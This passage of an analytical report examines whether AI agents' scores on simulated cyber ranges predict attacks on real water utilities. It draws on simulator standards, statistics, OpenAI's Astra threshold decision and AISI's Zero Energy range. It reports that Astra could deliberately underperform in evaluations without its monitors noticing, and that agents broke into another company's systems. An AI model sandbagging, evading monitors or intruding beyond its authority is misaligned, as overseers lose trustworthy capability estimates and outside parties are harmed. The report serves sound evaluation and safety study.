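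The other recommendation is to test side skills separately so that they do not distort the main score. For example, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck among the office computers in Cooling Tower. Starting some runs inside the plant network would show what such a model could do there.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a check that needs scores from several models. A score should rise and fall with scores on related tests (convergent evidence) and much less with scores on unrelated ones (discriminant evidence). If models always ranked in the same order on an industrial range as on an office one, evaluators would learn little from the industrial range that they had not learned from the office one. When AISI published its result, it could not make this comparison using completed attacks, because only one model had ever completed Cooling Tower.

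Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts performance in real use. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), anyone who picks a model to fill in tax forms by its reasoning score should first verify that the score correlates strongly with the relevant skill. An accountant could help test this by checking forms the models have filled in, but a similar test for attacks on water utilities would require several models' records at real utilities, which nobody should try to collect.

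### How other fields qualify simulators

Nuclear regulators rely on simulators when deciding whether a person may operate a reactor. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) maintains the US standard for these simulators, ANSI/ANS-3.5. A draft revision, ANS's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training* (1980), sets numerical tolerances, which later editions may have changed. It also requires at least 75 simulated malfunctions, and the simulator must trigger an alarm or automatic shutdown if and only if the plant would. Owners must repeat performance tests at least every four years, and sooner if the plant changes.

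In the 2018 edition of the standard, the American Nuclear Society (2019) dropped the fixed list of malfunctions because some did not apply to new reactor designs. That edition has separate tests for steady operation, sudden changes, training scenarios and the reactor core, as well as tests to run after an event.

Each simulator used to train nuclear plant operators normally copies one specific plant. *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training* (2022), a staff draft from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), counts 72 such simulators for about 4,500 licensed operators. It says that the close match lets examiners make pass-fail judgements with confidence. However, a 1987 rule, which the NRC summarised in 2001, required a walk-through of the plant in addition to the simulator test.

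Even the nuclear industry lacks plant data for some emergencies. NRC's *Simulator FAQs* says that in those cases experts should at least confirm that important values move in the expected direction and that no alarm is missing or unexpected. This check is much weaker than a 2% tolerance, and it does not replace the tests of steady operation and sudden changes. An industrial range could pass the check without anyone having a real plant's records.

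Aviation goes further in replacing the real system. Since 1980, airlines have been able to use advanced simulators for up to 100% of some required training and testing, according to the US aviation regulator's rule *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (FAA, 2006). The simulator must reproduce recorded manoeuvres within set limits. The flight figures below come from the tests the FAA published in 2016.

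| Simulator | What testers compare with the real system | Permitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Critical values, such as reactor power and steam pressure | 2% |
| Nuclear | Other displayed values that matter for operation | 10% |
| Nuclear | Drift during steady operation at full power | 2% in 60 minutes |
| Flight | Airspeed in a normal take-off | 3 knots |
| Flight | Pitch and angle of attack in a normal take-off | 1.5 degrees each |
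| Flight | Height in a normal take-off | 6 metres |
| Flight | Stopping distance on a wet runway | 61 metres or 10% |
| Flight | Delay before the instruments and motion system respond | 100 milliseconds |

A simulator that meets such limits can still be wrong outside the conditions that testers checked. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016) reports that many existing simulators might not represent the aircraft adequately in a full stall, when the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Poor simulation may have contributed to several airline accidents. The FAA therefore required simulators used for stall training to model the aircraft to at least 10 degrees beyond the stall angle, and an expert pilot to assess the result.

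In one of those accidents, the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, the aircraft went 13 degrees beyond the stall. The FAA kept 10 degrees as its minimum, noting that the aircraft reached 13 only after the pilot had responded wrongly several times over 30 seconds. The 10-degree minimum reflects what pilots usually do, which is reasonable for training but would be a poor guide to what a hostile agent might do.

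NASA's standard for models and simulations sets no universal tolerance. Babula, Bertch and colleagues describe it in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* as one of the agency's responses to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The current edition (NASA, 2024) requires a team to record what a model is for, the criteria for accepting it, and its domain of validation, which is the set of inputs for which its outputs agree well with real data or another accepted reference. The team uses these records to list the model's permissible uses, and anyone who proposes to use the model must check the proposed use against that list.

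The standard also grades the evidence on a scale from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4, where all outputs agree with data from the real system across its full operation, according to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a summary by the software company Validas. Few industrial ranges could claim a 4, but any of them could publish a list of permissible uses. The list might include comparing how well models move through an undefended network, but probably not estimating the chance of a flood. A draft of NASA's handbook for the standard (NASA (2026)) adds an appendix on writing such use statements.

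### Why these standards suit operators better than attackers

These standards work because people use the simulator in predictable ways. A trainee operator uses the same controls and procedures as in the real plant and tries to keep the reactor within its normal limits, so testers can list the situations that matter and check each one. The simulator only has to match what the operator sees and does, so the operating system running behind the panel doesn't matter.

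The operating system may matter a great deal to an attack by an agent. A nuclear training simulator may predict steam pressure to within 2% and still be useless for testing whether someone could break into the controllers. An attacking agent may also push the process into states that no operator would choose, where testers have the least data.

Small errors in a simulation matter more when an agent searches for actions that succeed. Suppose 2% of its attempts succeed in a way that would also work at the real plant, and another 1% succeed because of an error in the simulation. A third of the successes are then false, even though false successes make up only 1% of attempts. If the agent remembers what worked and repeats it, the proportion of successes that are false could grow much larger.

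A reactor operator's test score applies to one plant, whereas a claim about a "typical" utility covers many plants that the testers have never seen. Testing an agent that will operate a single named waterworks is closer to the reactor operator's case, although the agent may still exploit errors in the simulation.

National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) quotes a US defence directive that calls for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". Industrial ranges should aim for the same, but nobody can set a tolerance for what an adversary will try next in the way that the FAA sets one for airspeed.

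### What an industrial range would need

It would take more than one study to justify applying a score from a simulated range to real utilities. Five kinds of evidence would each address a different reason to doubt that the score transfers.

| Evidence | Doubt it would reduce | Published for tests of AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity for the stated use | The range may not behave like a real utility | Apparently not, beyond checks on small parts of other testbeds |
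| Scores with one feature changed at a time | The score may depend on a feature that real utilities lack | In part |
| Agreement between testbeds | The score may depend on one builder's choices | Apparently not for whole attacks |
| Human baselines | The task may be easier or harder than it looks | For short tasks and puzzles |
| Comparison with isolated real equipment | The attack may work only in software | For single controllers |

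To support a claim about water utilities, a simulation would have to be accurate enough for that use. Researchers would have to compare traces from the simulated plant with traces from a real one, including under abnormal conditions such as a tank close to overflowing. They would also have to compare the simulated network with those of real utilities, including their passwords, remote connections and alarms. The published results from PNNL's simulated water plant and AISI's cyber ranges include no measurements of this kind.

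Testers could change one feature of the simulation at a time, running the same model with and without a defender, a safety system or a planted flaw. PLCBench did some of this by varying what the agent could see and whether the controller was real, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* added defenders to ordinary networks. However, changing one feature at a time can miss the effects of combinations. For example, a flat network lets the agent finish sooner, which may make a large difference only when someone is watching.

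Testers would need about 120 runs with the feature and 120 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 30% to 15%. At 100 million tokens a run, testing one feature could take as many as 24 billion tokens. Recording how far each run gets, instead of only whether it finishes, would usually reduce the number of runs needed.

If several teams each built a testbed of a small waterworks and the same models did about equally well in all of them, the result would be less likely to depend on one team's choices. The teams would have to work independently, because two testbeds with the same stock factory scene and the same planted flaws could agree perfectly while sharing the same mistakes. The published tests can't be used for this comparison because they set different tasks.

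**Human baselines.** AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its short hacking tasks and estimated the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. The Dragos contest compared one agent with human teams, but only on puzzles. The most useful people to test would be professional penetration testers, because they attack real utilities with the owners' permission, and their success there could be compared with their success on the simulated range. If they got into the control network at 20% of small utilities but completed the range 80% of the time, the range would clearly be too easy. Evaluators still could not predict an agent's success at real utilities by dividing its score by four, since different steps may be difficult for the agent.

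Testers could repeat an attack from the range on isolated real equipment, such as a retired pumping station or a new one not yet connected to the town, without endangering anyone. They would compare the traces and the outcomes, including whether the pump stopped, for how long, and whether the safety devices intervened. PLCBench's comparison of real and software controllers is the closest published example, and Booz Allen used real equipment without a matched simulation. Neither approach yet extends to a whole waterworks.

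### Three successes in ten runs

Even the success rate inside the range is uncertain after ten runs. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty, and it works reasonably well for small samples:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, the interval is 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%.

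The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and the true rate is constant. It applies only to that model version, with that scaffold and token limit, in that range.

Ten runs are also too few for most comparisons. The same version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's office range in six of ten attempts, more often than it completed Cooling Tower. This is weak evidence that Cooling Tower is harder, because a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time if the two ranges were equally hard for the model, according to Fisher's exact test.

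### One range and many facilities

A different calculation applies to the step from the range to all utilities. Suppose a share *w* of facilities resembles the range closely enough for the model's success rate there, *s*, to apply to them. The rate at the other facilities, *u*, is unknown. The overall rate is then:

R = w × s + (1 − w) × u

If 20% of facilities resemble the range and the model succeeds at 30% of those, they contribute 6 percentage points to its overall success rate. The other 80% could add anywhere from 0 points, if the model always fails there, to 80 points, if it always succeeds. Without further evidence, the overall rate could be anywhere from 6% to 86%.

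More runs in the same range barely change these limits:

| Successes and runs | 95% interval for the range | Possible rate over all facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | 2% to 92% |
| 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% | 4% to 88% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 27% to 33% | 5% to 87% |
| Exactly 30%, known for certain | 30% | 6% to 86% |

The extra runs make the estimate of *s* more precise but provide no information about *u*, which accounts for most of the interval's width. Evaluators would learn far more from a second range that represents a different group of utilities. If that group made up half of all facilities and the model succeeded at 10% of them, the overall success rate would lie between 11% and 41%. Even without a second range, showing that the model succeeds at no more than 40% of facilities in the unknown group would cut the original upper limit from 86% to 38%.

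The 20% share needs evidence too. Researchers would have to survey a random sample of utilities and record the features that matter, such as remote access, default passwords, separate level switches and night staffing. If 10 out of 50 resembled the range, the 95% interval for the share would run from about 11% to 33%. Utilities that volunteer for such a survey are probably better run than others, so a sample of volunteers could make the sector look safer than it is. Little evidence exists so far. Ortiz and colleagues analysed three real networks, only one of which belonged to a water facility.

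An average success rate can hide how risk varies between facilities, which matters for planning defences. A rate of 30% could mean that every attempt has a 30% chance of success at every utility. After five independent attempts on each, about 83% of utilities would have suffered a disruption. It could also mean that the model always succeeds at 30% of utilities and never at the rest. Repeated attempts would then still disrupt only 30% of utilities, and those would be the ones to fix. Evaluators can distinguish these cases only if they report results for each kind of facility.

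### Scores that are too low

All these calculations assume the score fairly measures what the model can do, but testers often restrict the model. In its short hacking tasks, AISI deliberately limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Under this token limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

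AISI reports that recent models gain the most from higher token limits, so the limit can change how models rank as well as their scores. Scaffolds can also change rankings. A change of scaffold moved Claude Sonnet 5 from near the bottom of Booz Allen's ranking to close to the leader.

The risk of underestimating a model is greatest when it fails every run. If it fails all ten runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate still extends to 28%. That interval applies only to the scaffold and budget tested, so an attacker with a better scaffold or a larger budget could succeed more often.

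If the 30% success rate from the range is only a minimum, the lower limit for all facilities stays at 6%, but the upper limit rises from 86% to 100%, because a stronger set-up might succeed everywhere. The lower limit is safe only if the facilities treated as similar to the range really are. If they have staff who respond to alarms and the range does not, the true rate at those facilities could be well below 30%, and the 6% limit would no longer hold.

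Testers can reduce this problem by reporting results at several token budgets and with more than one scaffold. If the model does no better with 100 million tokens than with 50 million, the token limit is probably not holding it back. If its performance is still rising at the largest budget, the score should count as a minimum for what the model can do in that range.

Results also go out of date as models improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year. A utility's pumps and controllers may hardly change in that time, but even a range that still matches the plant would need new runs with current models.

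## Using test results to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

Developers have to decide how to protect a new model before anyone knows how well its test scores transfer to real facilities. Some set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards or restrict the model. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking, and in September it concluded that Astra had. None of the tests it described when announcing that conclusion involved an industrial system.

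### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. Each has two conditions, and a model reaches the threshold by meeting at least one of them. A "hardened" target is one whose owner has taken extra steps to resist attack.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | Automates whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turns them into working attacks, without human help |
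| Second condition | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations | Devises and carries out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |
| When OpenAI requires safeguards against severe harm | Before release | During development as well |

Three of the four conditions mention hardened targets. None mentions industrial systems, although OpenAI lists the hacking of "military or industrial systems" among the dangers of a Critical model. OpenAI later explained that the High level includes models that meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Cooling Tower is an undefended range, so even a perfect score there wouldn't show whether a model can help intruders avoid detection.

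The thresholds are a poor guide to the risk facing a small waterworks. A model could be well short of the Critical threshold and still get into a plant that still uses default passwords. OpenAI's framework also focuses on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A flooded pump room falls far below that level, though OpenAI says its safeguards also cover many lesser harms.

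To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance which scores would suggest that it has. It can add expert testing, and an internal group then weighs all the evidence. Testers are supposed to imitate a capable attacker by using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use.

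One step in this process fits badly with that principle. If the automated scores stay below the preset levels, the group may conclude that the model lacks the ability and recommend no further action. That is reasonable only if a model with the ability would almost certainly have scored higher.

### The Astra decision

OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this view the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It tightened security around the model, restricted its access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

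Twenty-five days later, on September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. It described evidence from benchmarks and from tests by experts.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have learned about some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, Astra scored only 39% on that version. The newer flaws may have been harder, but a developer that had relied on the public benchmark alone would have overestimated the model's ability. Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

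The experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. It also escaped the browser's sandbox, which is meant to keep a malicious page from reaching the rest of the computer.

These tests avoid much of the transfer problem that industrial ranges have. A laboratory can run the same browser that people use at home, so a flaw found in the laboratory copy is also in theirs, but no laboratory has an exact copy of a town's waterworks. OpenAI still had to extrapolate, because the first Critical condition refers to "many" systems and the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system.

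The designation is therefore weak evidence of whether Astra could overfill a tank. It is more relevant to the start of an attack, because a plant's office computers also run browsers and ordinary operating systems.

The decision is easy to confuse with OpenAI's two-week pause of some of its training that same summer, including some of Astra's. OpenAI paused that training because its agents had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* describes both concerns as part of the background to the release. Only the controls and delays that followed the August 7 finding count as effects of applying the threshold.

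### What Irregular concluded about hardened targets

Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment in Anthropic's incidents, evaluated GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. In its main test, the model attacked real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
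|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were not very accurate. That makes it harder to say what ability the Elite challenges would have revealed. None of the targets Irregular describes is industrial.

Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This appears to contradict OpenAI, which had reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.

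Both findings could be correct. Irregular found that Astra could attack a browser component, but only tested this with the browser's sandbox switched off. It notes that a complete attack would normally need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. OpenAI reports that Astra did escape from a sandbox. The targets may have differed, or OpenAI's experts may have given the model more time or guidance. If they guided it closely, their result would be weaker evidence that Astra meets the first Critical condition, which requires the model to work without human help.

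A failure in Irregular's tests doesn't cancel a success in OpenAI's, because one sound demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something. Before concluding that a model can't do it, testers have to consider whether any of the attempts they didn't make would have worked.

In Irregular's smaller tests, Astra scored 52% on evasion, about the same as its predecessor's 51%, although it had improved at almost everything else. A model could therefore cross a threshold based on finding flaws while still being fairly easy to catch, which matters more to plants with security staff.

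### Why "cannot rule out" needs different evidence from "has shown"

Testers need a success that matches every part of the definition before they can say that Astra has shown Critical ability. If they say only that they "cannot rule out Critical ability", they are describing their evidence rather than the model. That statement is true of any model that nobody has tested, so it is useful only when new results have brought a model close to the threshold, as OpenAI says they had in August.

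Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or to lack it, and they test it in a range. A model with the ability would complete the range 60% of the time and otherwise fail because of a poor scaffold or a small token budget. A model without it would complete the range 20% of the time by exploiting an error in the simulation. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model has the ability after each result:

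After a success: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

After a failure: 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 33%

The success is enough to say "cannot rule out" but not "has shown". The failure lowers the probability to one in three, which is still far too high to rule the ability out. With these numbers, an evaluator could truthfully say "cannot rule out" after either result.

A failed test can soon become outdated as evidence of what current models can do in an industrial network, as happened with Cooling Tower. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best average on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, with 71.4% against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It still failed Cooling Tower, which no model had completed at that point. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed it.

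A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. This happened when researchers pushed the model to evade the monitors, so it does not show that Astra does so unprompted. But a clean monitoring record can't by itself establish that a low score reflects the model's true ability. Under the framework, OpenAI should respond by improving its testing methods or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

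### Zero Energy

AISI published a much stronger range result on December 1, 2026. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new range, Zero Energy, intended to test whether models can find their own way through a carefully designed company network. The range simulates the office computers of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, it does not represent an energy company or contain a physical process.

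AISI planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. It built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The work took five months. The models received one objective, to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section, and no advice on how to do it.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

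| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, with a twelfth cut short by a technical fault | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 100% for its success rate. Chance alone clearly doesn't explain this result, so the remaining doubts are about how well the simulated network represents real facilities.

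AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the scores do not describe what an ordinary customer could do with the released models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several other limits that AISI acknowledges. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no people or AI systems responding to alerts. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment.

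AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer computers. The models still had no passwords, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after getting a foothold.

AISI says the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, in particular the condition about novel attacks from start to finish. Taking that condition apart shows that the support is uneven:

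| Part of the condition | What happened in Zero Energy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Given only a high-level goal | The models received the objective and nothing else | Strong |
| Novel strategy | They formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before | Strong |
| From start to finish | They did not have to break in from outside | Partial |
| Hardened target | The network followed many standard defensive practices, but some protections were off and nobody responded | Partial |

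AISI's reading seems fair as long as the claim states that Astra started with a foothold inside the network. OpenAI's browser tests suggest that Astra might have been able to break in without one, but nobody has published a run in which it broke in and then carried out the rest of the attack. The next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point outside the network and another inside it, which should make it possible to tell the two abilities apart.

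The lack of defenders in simulated tests may matter less for some real organisations than it first appears. CISA's testers gained far-reaching control of the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to estimate how common such failures are.

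Some of the limits could have made the models' scores too low. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A real company would have cloud services and employees, which give an intruder more ways in but also more to work through.

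News coverage made the result look even more dramatic. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, compares the model's fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months AISI spent building the range. The median run took about three times as long as the fastest. Thesis9 adds that comparing the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it doesn't show how human attackers would have done.

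Zero Energy makes it more plausible that a current model could get through a water utility's well-run office network without a planted flaw. The first version of Mythos Preview could not do this even in the easier setting of Cooling Tower. Zero Energy provides no evidence about whether a model could cross into the control network or keep a process in a harmful state.

### The case for acting before transfer is established

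Those who favour early safeguards can argue that real-world proof of a dangerous capability usually comes only after damage has been done. A developer that waits until someone has used its model to cut off a town's water will be too late to protect that town. It may also be too late to protect others, because it can't take back model weights it has already released.

Evidence from real attacks can also change quickly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to that summer's rush of software fixes. Two months later, NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). A developer that had taken the lack of attacks in September as reassurance would have been relying on evidence that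 was out of date within two months. In *Cyber chief* (2026), NCSC warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

The Astra decision illustrates the risk of waiting for a confirming test result. OpenAI applied its Critical safeguards by early September, and AISI published its supporting result in December. Had OpenAI waited for that result, attackers could have had three months with a less protected model. However, the case for acting early is weaker than this example makes it look, because people notice early warnings that turn out to be right more than restrictions that were never needed.

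NCSC also treated Zero Energy as a reason to act, without waiting for a test on a defended network. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it told organisations that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus". That advice is easier to justify than restrictions on a model, because a utility that replaces its default passwords is better off even if the alarm was false.

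### The cost of false alarms

Restrictions on a model also limit people who would use it for defence. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks not directly related to security. Campus Technology reports that the widely released version helps with code review and software fixes but refuses to build demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw. A utility's security team may need such a demonstration to persuade managers to pay for a planned outage. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the more advanced abilities.

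Restricting the strongest model can also do little to stop attackers who use open models. NCSC attributes much of the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks to ready-made attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and says the attackers are exploiting no new weaknesses. OpenAI's framework accounts for part of this problem. If another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own under certain conditions, including that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

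Unvalidated industrial ranges would probably make such mistakes more common. For example, a model might flood a simulated waterworks because the range has no level switch, and the developer might respond by making the model refuse questions about PLC programming. Engineers at real plants would lose a useful tool, but the change would hardly affect an attacker whose main difficulty was getting past the office network. The developer might also believe it had dealt with the danger.

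### Weighing the two errors

The disagreement is partly about costs, which a simple calculation can separate from the evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *F* the cost of restricting a harmless model and *M* the cost of failing to restrict a dangerous one. If the restrictions work, they are worthwhile on average when:

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the developer should act when *p* is above 50%. In the earlier example, it would restrict the model after a success in the range, when *p* is 75%, and release it without restrictions after a failure, when *p* is 33%. If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as harmful as the other mistake, the developer should act when *p* is above about 5%.

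At that point the range stops being useful, because the developer would restrict the model whether it failed or succeeded. A failure would bring *p* below 5% only if a model with the ability completed the range at least 96% of the time, rather than the 60% in the example. People who want early safeguards therefore have as much reason as their critics to want better ranges and more thorough attempts to bring out a model's full ability. Without these improvements, the cautious rule applies to every model near the threshold, whatever its test result.

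The calculation also depends on the safeguard, because *F* is small for some and large for others. Extra monitoring and a short delay impose little burden and are easy to reverse, so a finding of "cannot rule out" can justify them. Refusing a whole category of legitimate work for years needs stronger evidence. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern when it introduced internal controls in August and limited customers' access after further tests.

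The same approach would suit an industrial range. Three successes in ten attempts at Cooling Tower would be a good reason to monitor requests involving industrial controllers more closely and to retest the model with defenders present, but not enough to justify refusing to help a waterworks engineer diagnose a sticking inlet valve.

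## Using simulated trials to decide whether an agent may run in a plant

A plant owner can let an operating agent work at the real plant in small steps, starting with no control at all, and check at each step whether the simulated results still hold. Nobody could responsibly test an attacking agent this way. Engineers have already taken controllers trained in simulation or on recorded data and used them at a chemical plant, several cooling systems and a fusion experiment. The best-documented cases date from 2018 to 2022, and none of the controllers is a language model, but these cases are still the most direct evidence of how well an operating agent's results transfer. In most of them, the engineers had to correct something along the way.

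Most of these controllers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

In early 2022, an AI controller ran part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. It set two valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, to produce an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional automation had failed there because rain and sudden temperature changes upset the level in the column, so operators had adjusted the valves by hand.

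Yokogawa, the automation company that built the controller, had already tried the method on a three-tank training rig with artificial disturbances (Yokogawa, 2022). For the column, it built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller on that. Engineers then checked the controller's choices against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and asked whether veteran operators agreed with those choices. According to Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators entered the controller's valve settings by hand before it controlled the valves directly. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an action unless set conditions are met, and had a plan for AI malfunctions.

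The column's products met their specifications throughout the 35 days. A plant staff member recalled several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller worked for almost a year without problems while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. The plant's owner then formally adopted it. Yokogawa, which sells the technology, doesn't describe any period in which the AI and the operators alternated under similar conditions, so other changes at the plant could account for part of the saving.

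Yokogawa's two accounts also differ on how well the controller handled changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement says the same control model could stay in use after modifications during a shutdown. The customer story says a revised model replaced the first in April 2022, after engineers analysed the first one's behaviour. Both could be true if the old model would still have worked. But the first account suggests that simulator training was enough, while the second suggests that data from the real column improved the result.

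Yokogawa (2025) later announced that several such controllers were working together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They had also trained on a simulator, and the plant introduced them in three phases. Initial results showed 10% to 15% less steam use and about 5% less electricity use, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

### Cooling systems that learned from records

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that began recommending cooling settings to operators at Google's data centres in 2016. The operators learned from the recommendations but found them laborious to carry out, so Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind let the system control the cooling directly.

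Every five minutes, the new system chose settings and checked them against a list of safety limits, and the local controls checked them again. Engineers kept it within a narrower range than they might have, giving up some savings for safety. Operators could take over at any time. The system improved energy efficiency over past performance by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months.

DeepMind then tried a similar method on the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team had no accurate simulator of either plant and started with less than a year of records from the existing controller, which followed fixed rules.

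The project nearly failed because of those records. The old controller had kept many settings the same in them, so the AI's model learned to predict energy use from other measurements and often ignored the settings completely. Its predictions matched the records well but did not help it choose settings. A model of the example water tank could fail in the same way if the inlet valve had been half open in every record. However many records there were, they would not show what happens when the valve opens fully.

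Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They then cut the number of measurements the model used from 176 to 50. They also trained it only on data from periods when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. Some of these changes increased the model's average prediction error, so the model that best matches a plant's records may not be the best one to control it.

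They also had to correct the plant data and the rules. Some sensors were stuck or gave physically impossible readings. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, which the building managers had never had to write down before. Some of the limits conflicted, leaving the AI with no permitted action. The old controller took over whenever that happened or the AI broke a limit by more than an agreed amount. Staff then had to switch the AI back on by hand.

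The test was much more careful than most. The AI and the old controller alternated days for three months at each site. The analysis left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building. It saved less in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment was close to its limits and the AI had fewer choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

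The AI also adapted to a faulty sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the thermometer used to check that the water stayed below 45°F, so the AI learned to set that chiller to 47°F. This saved energy and kept the water within the limit. But if a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would produce water 2°F above the limit until the AI adapted again. Tests in a simulator with perfect sensors would not have shown this adaptation or its risk.

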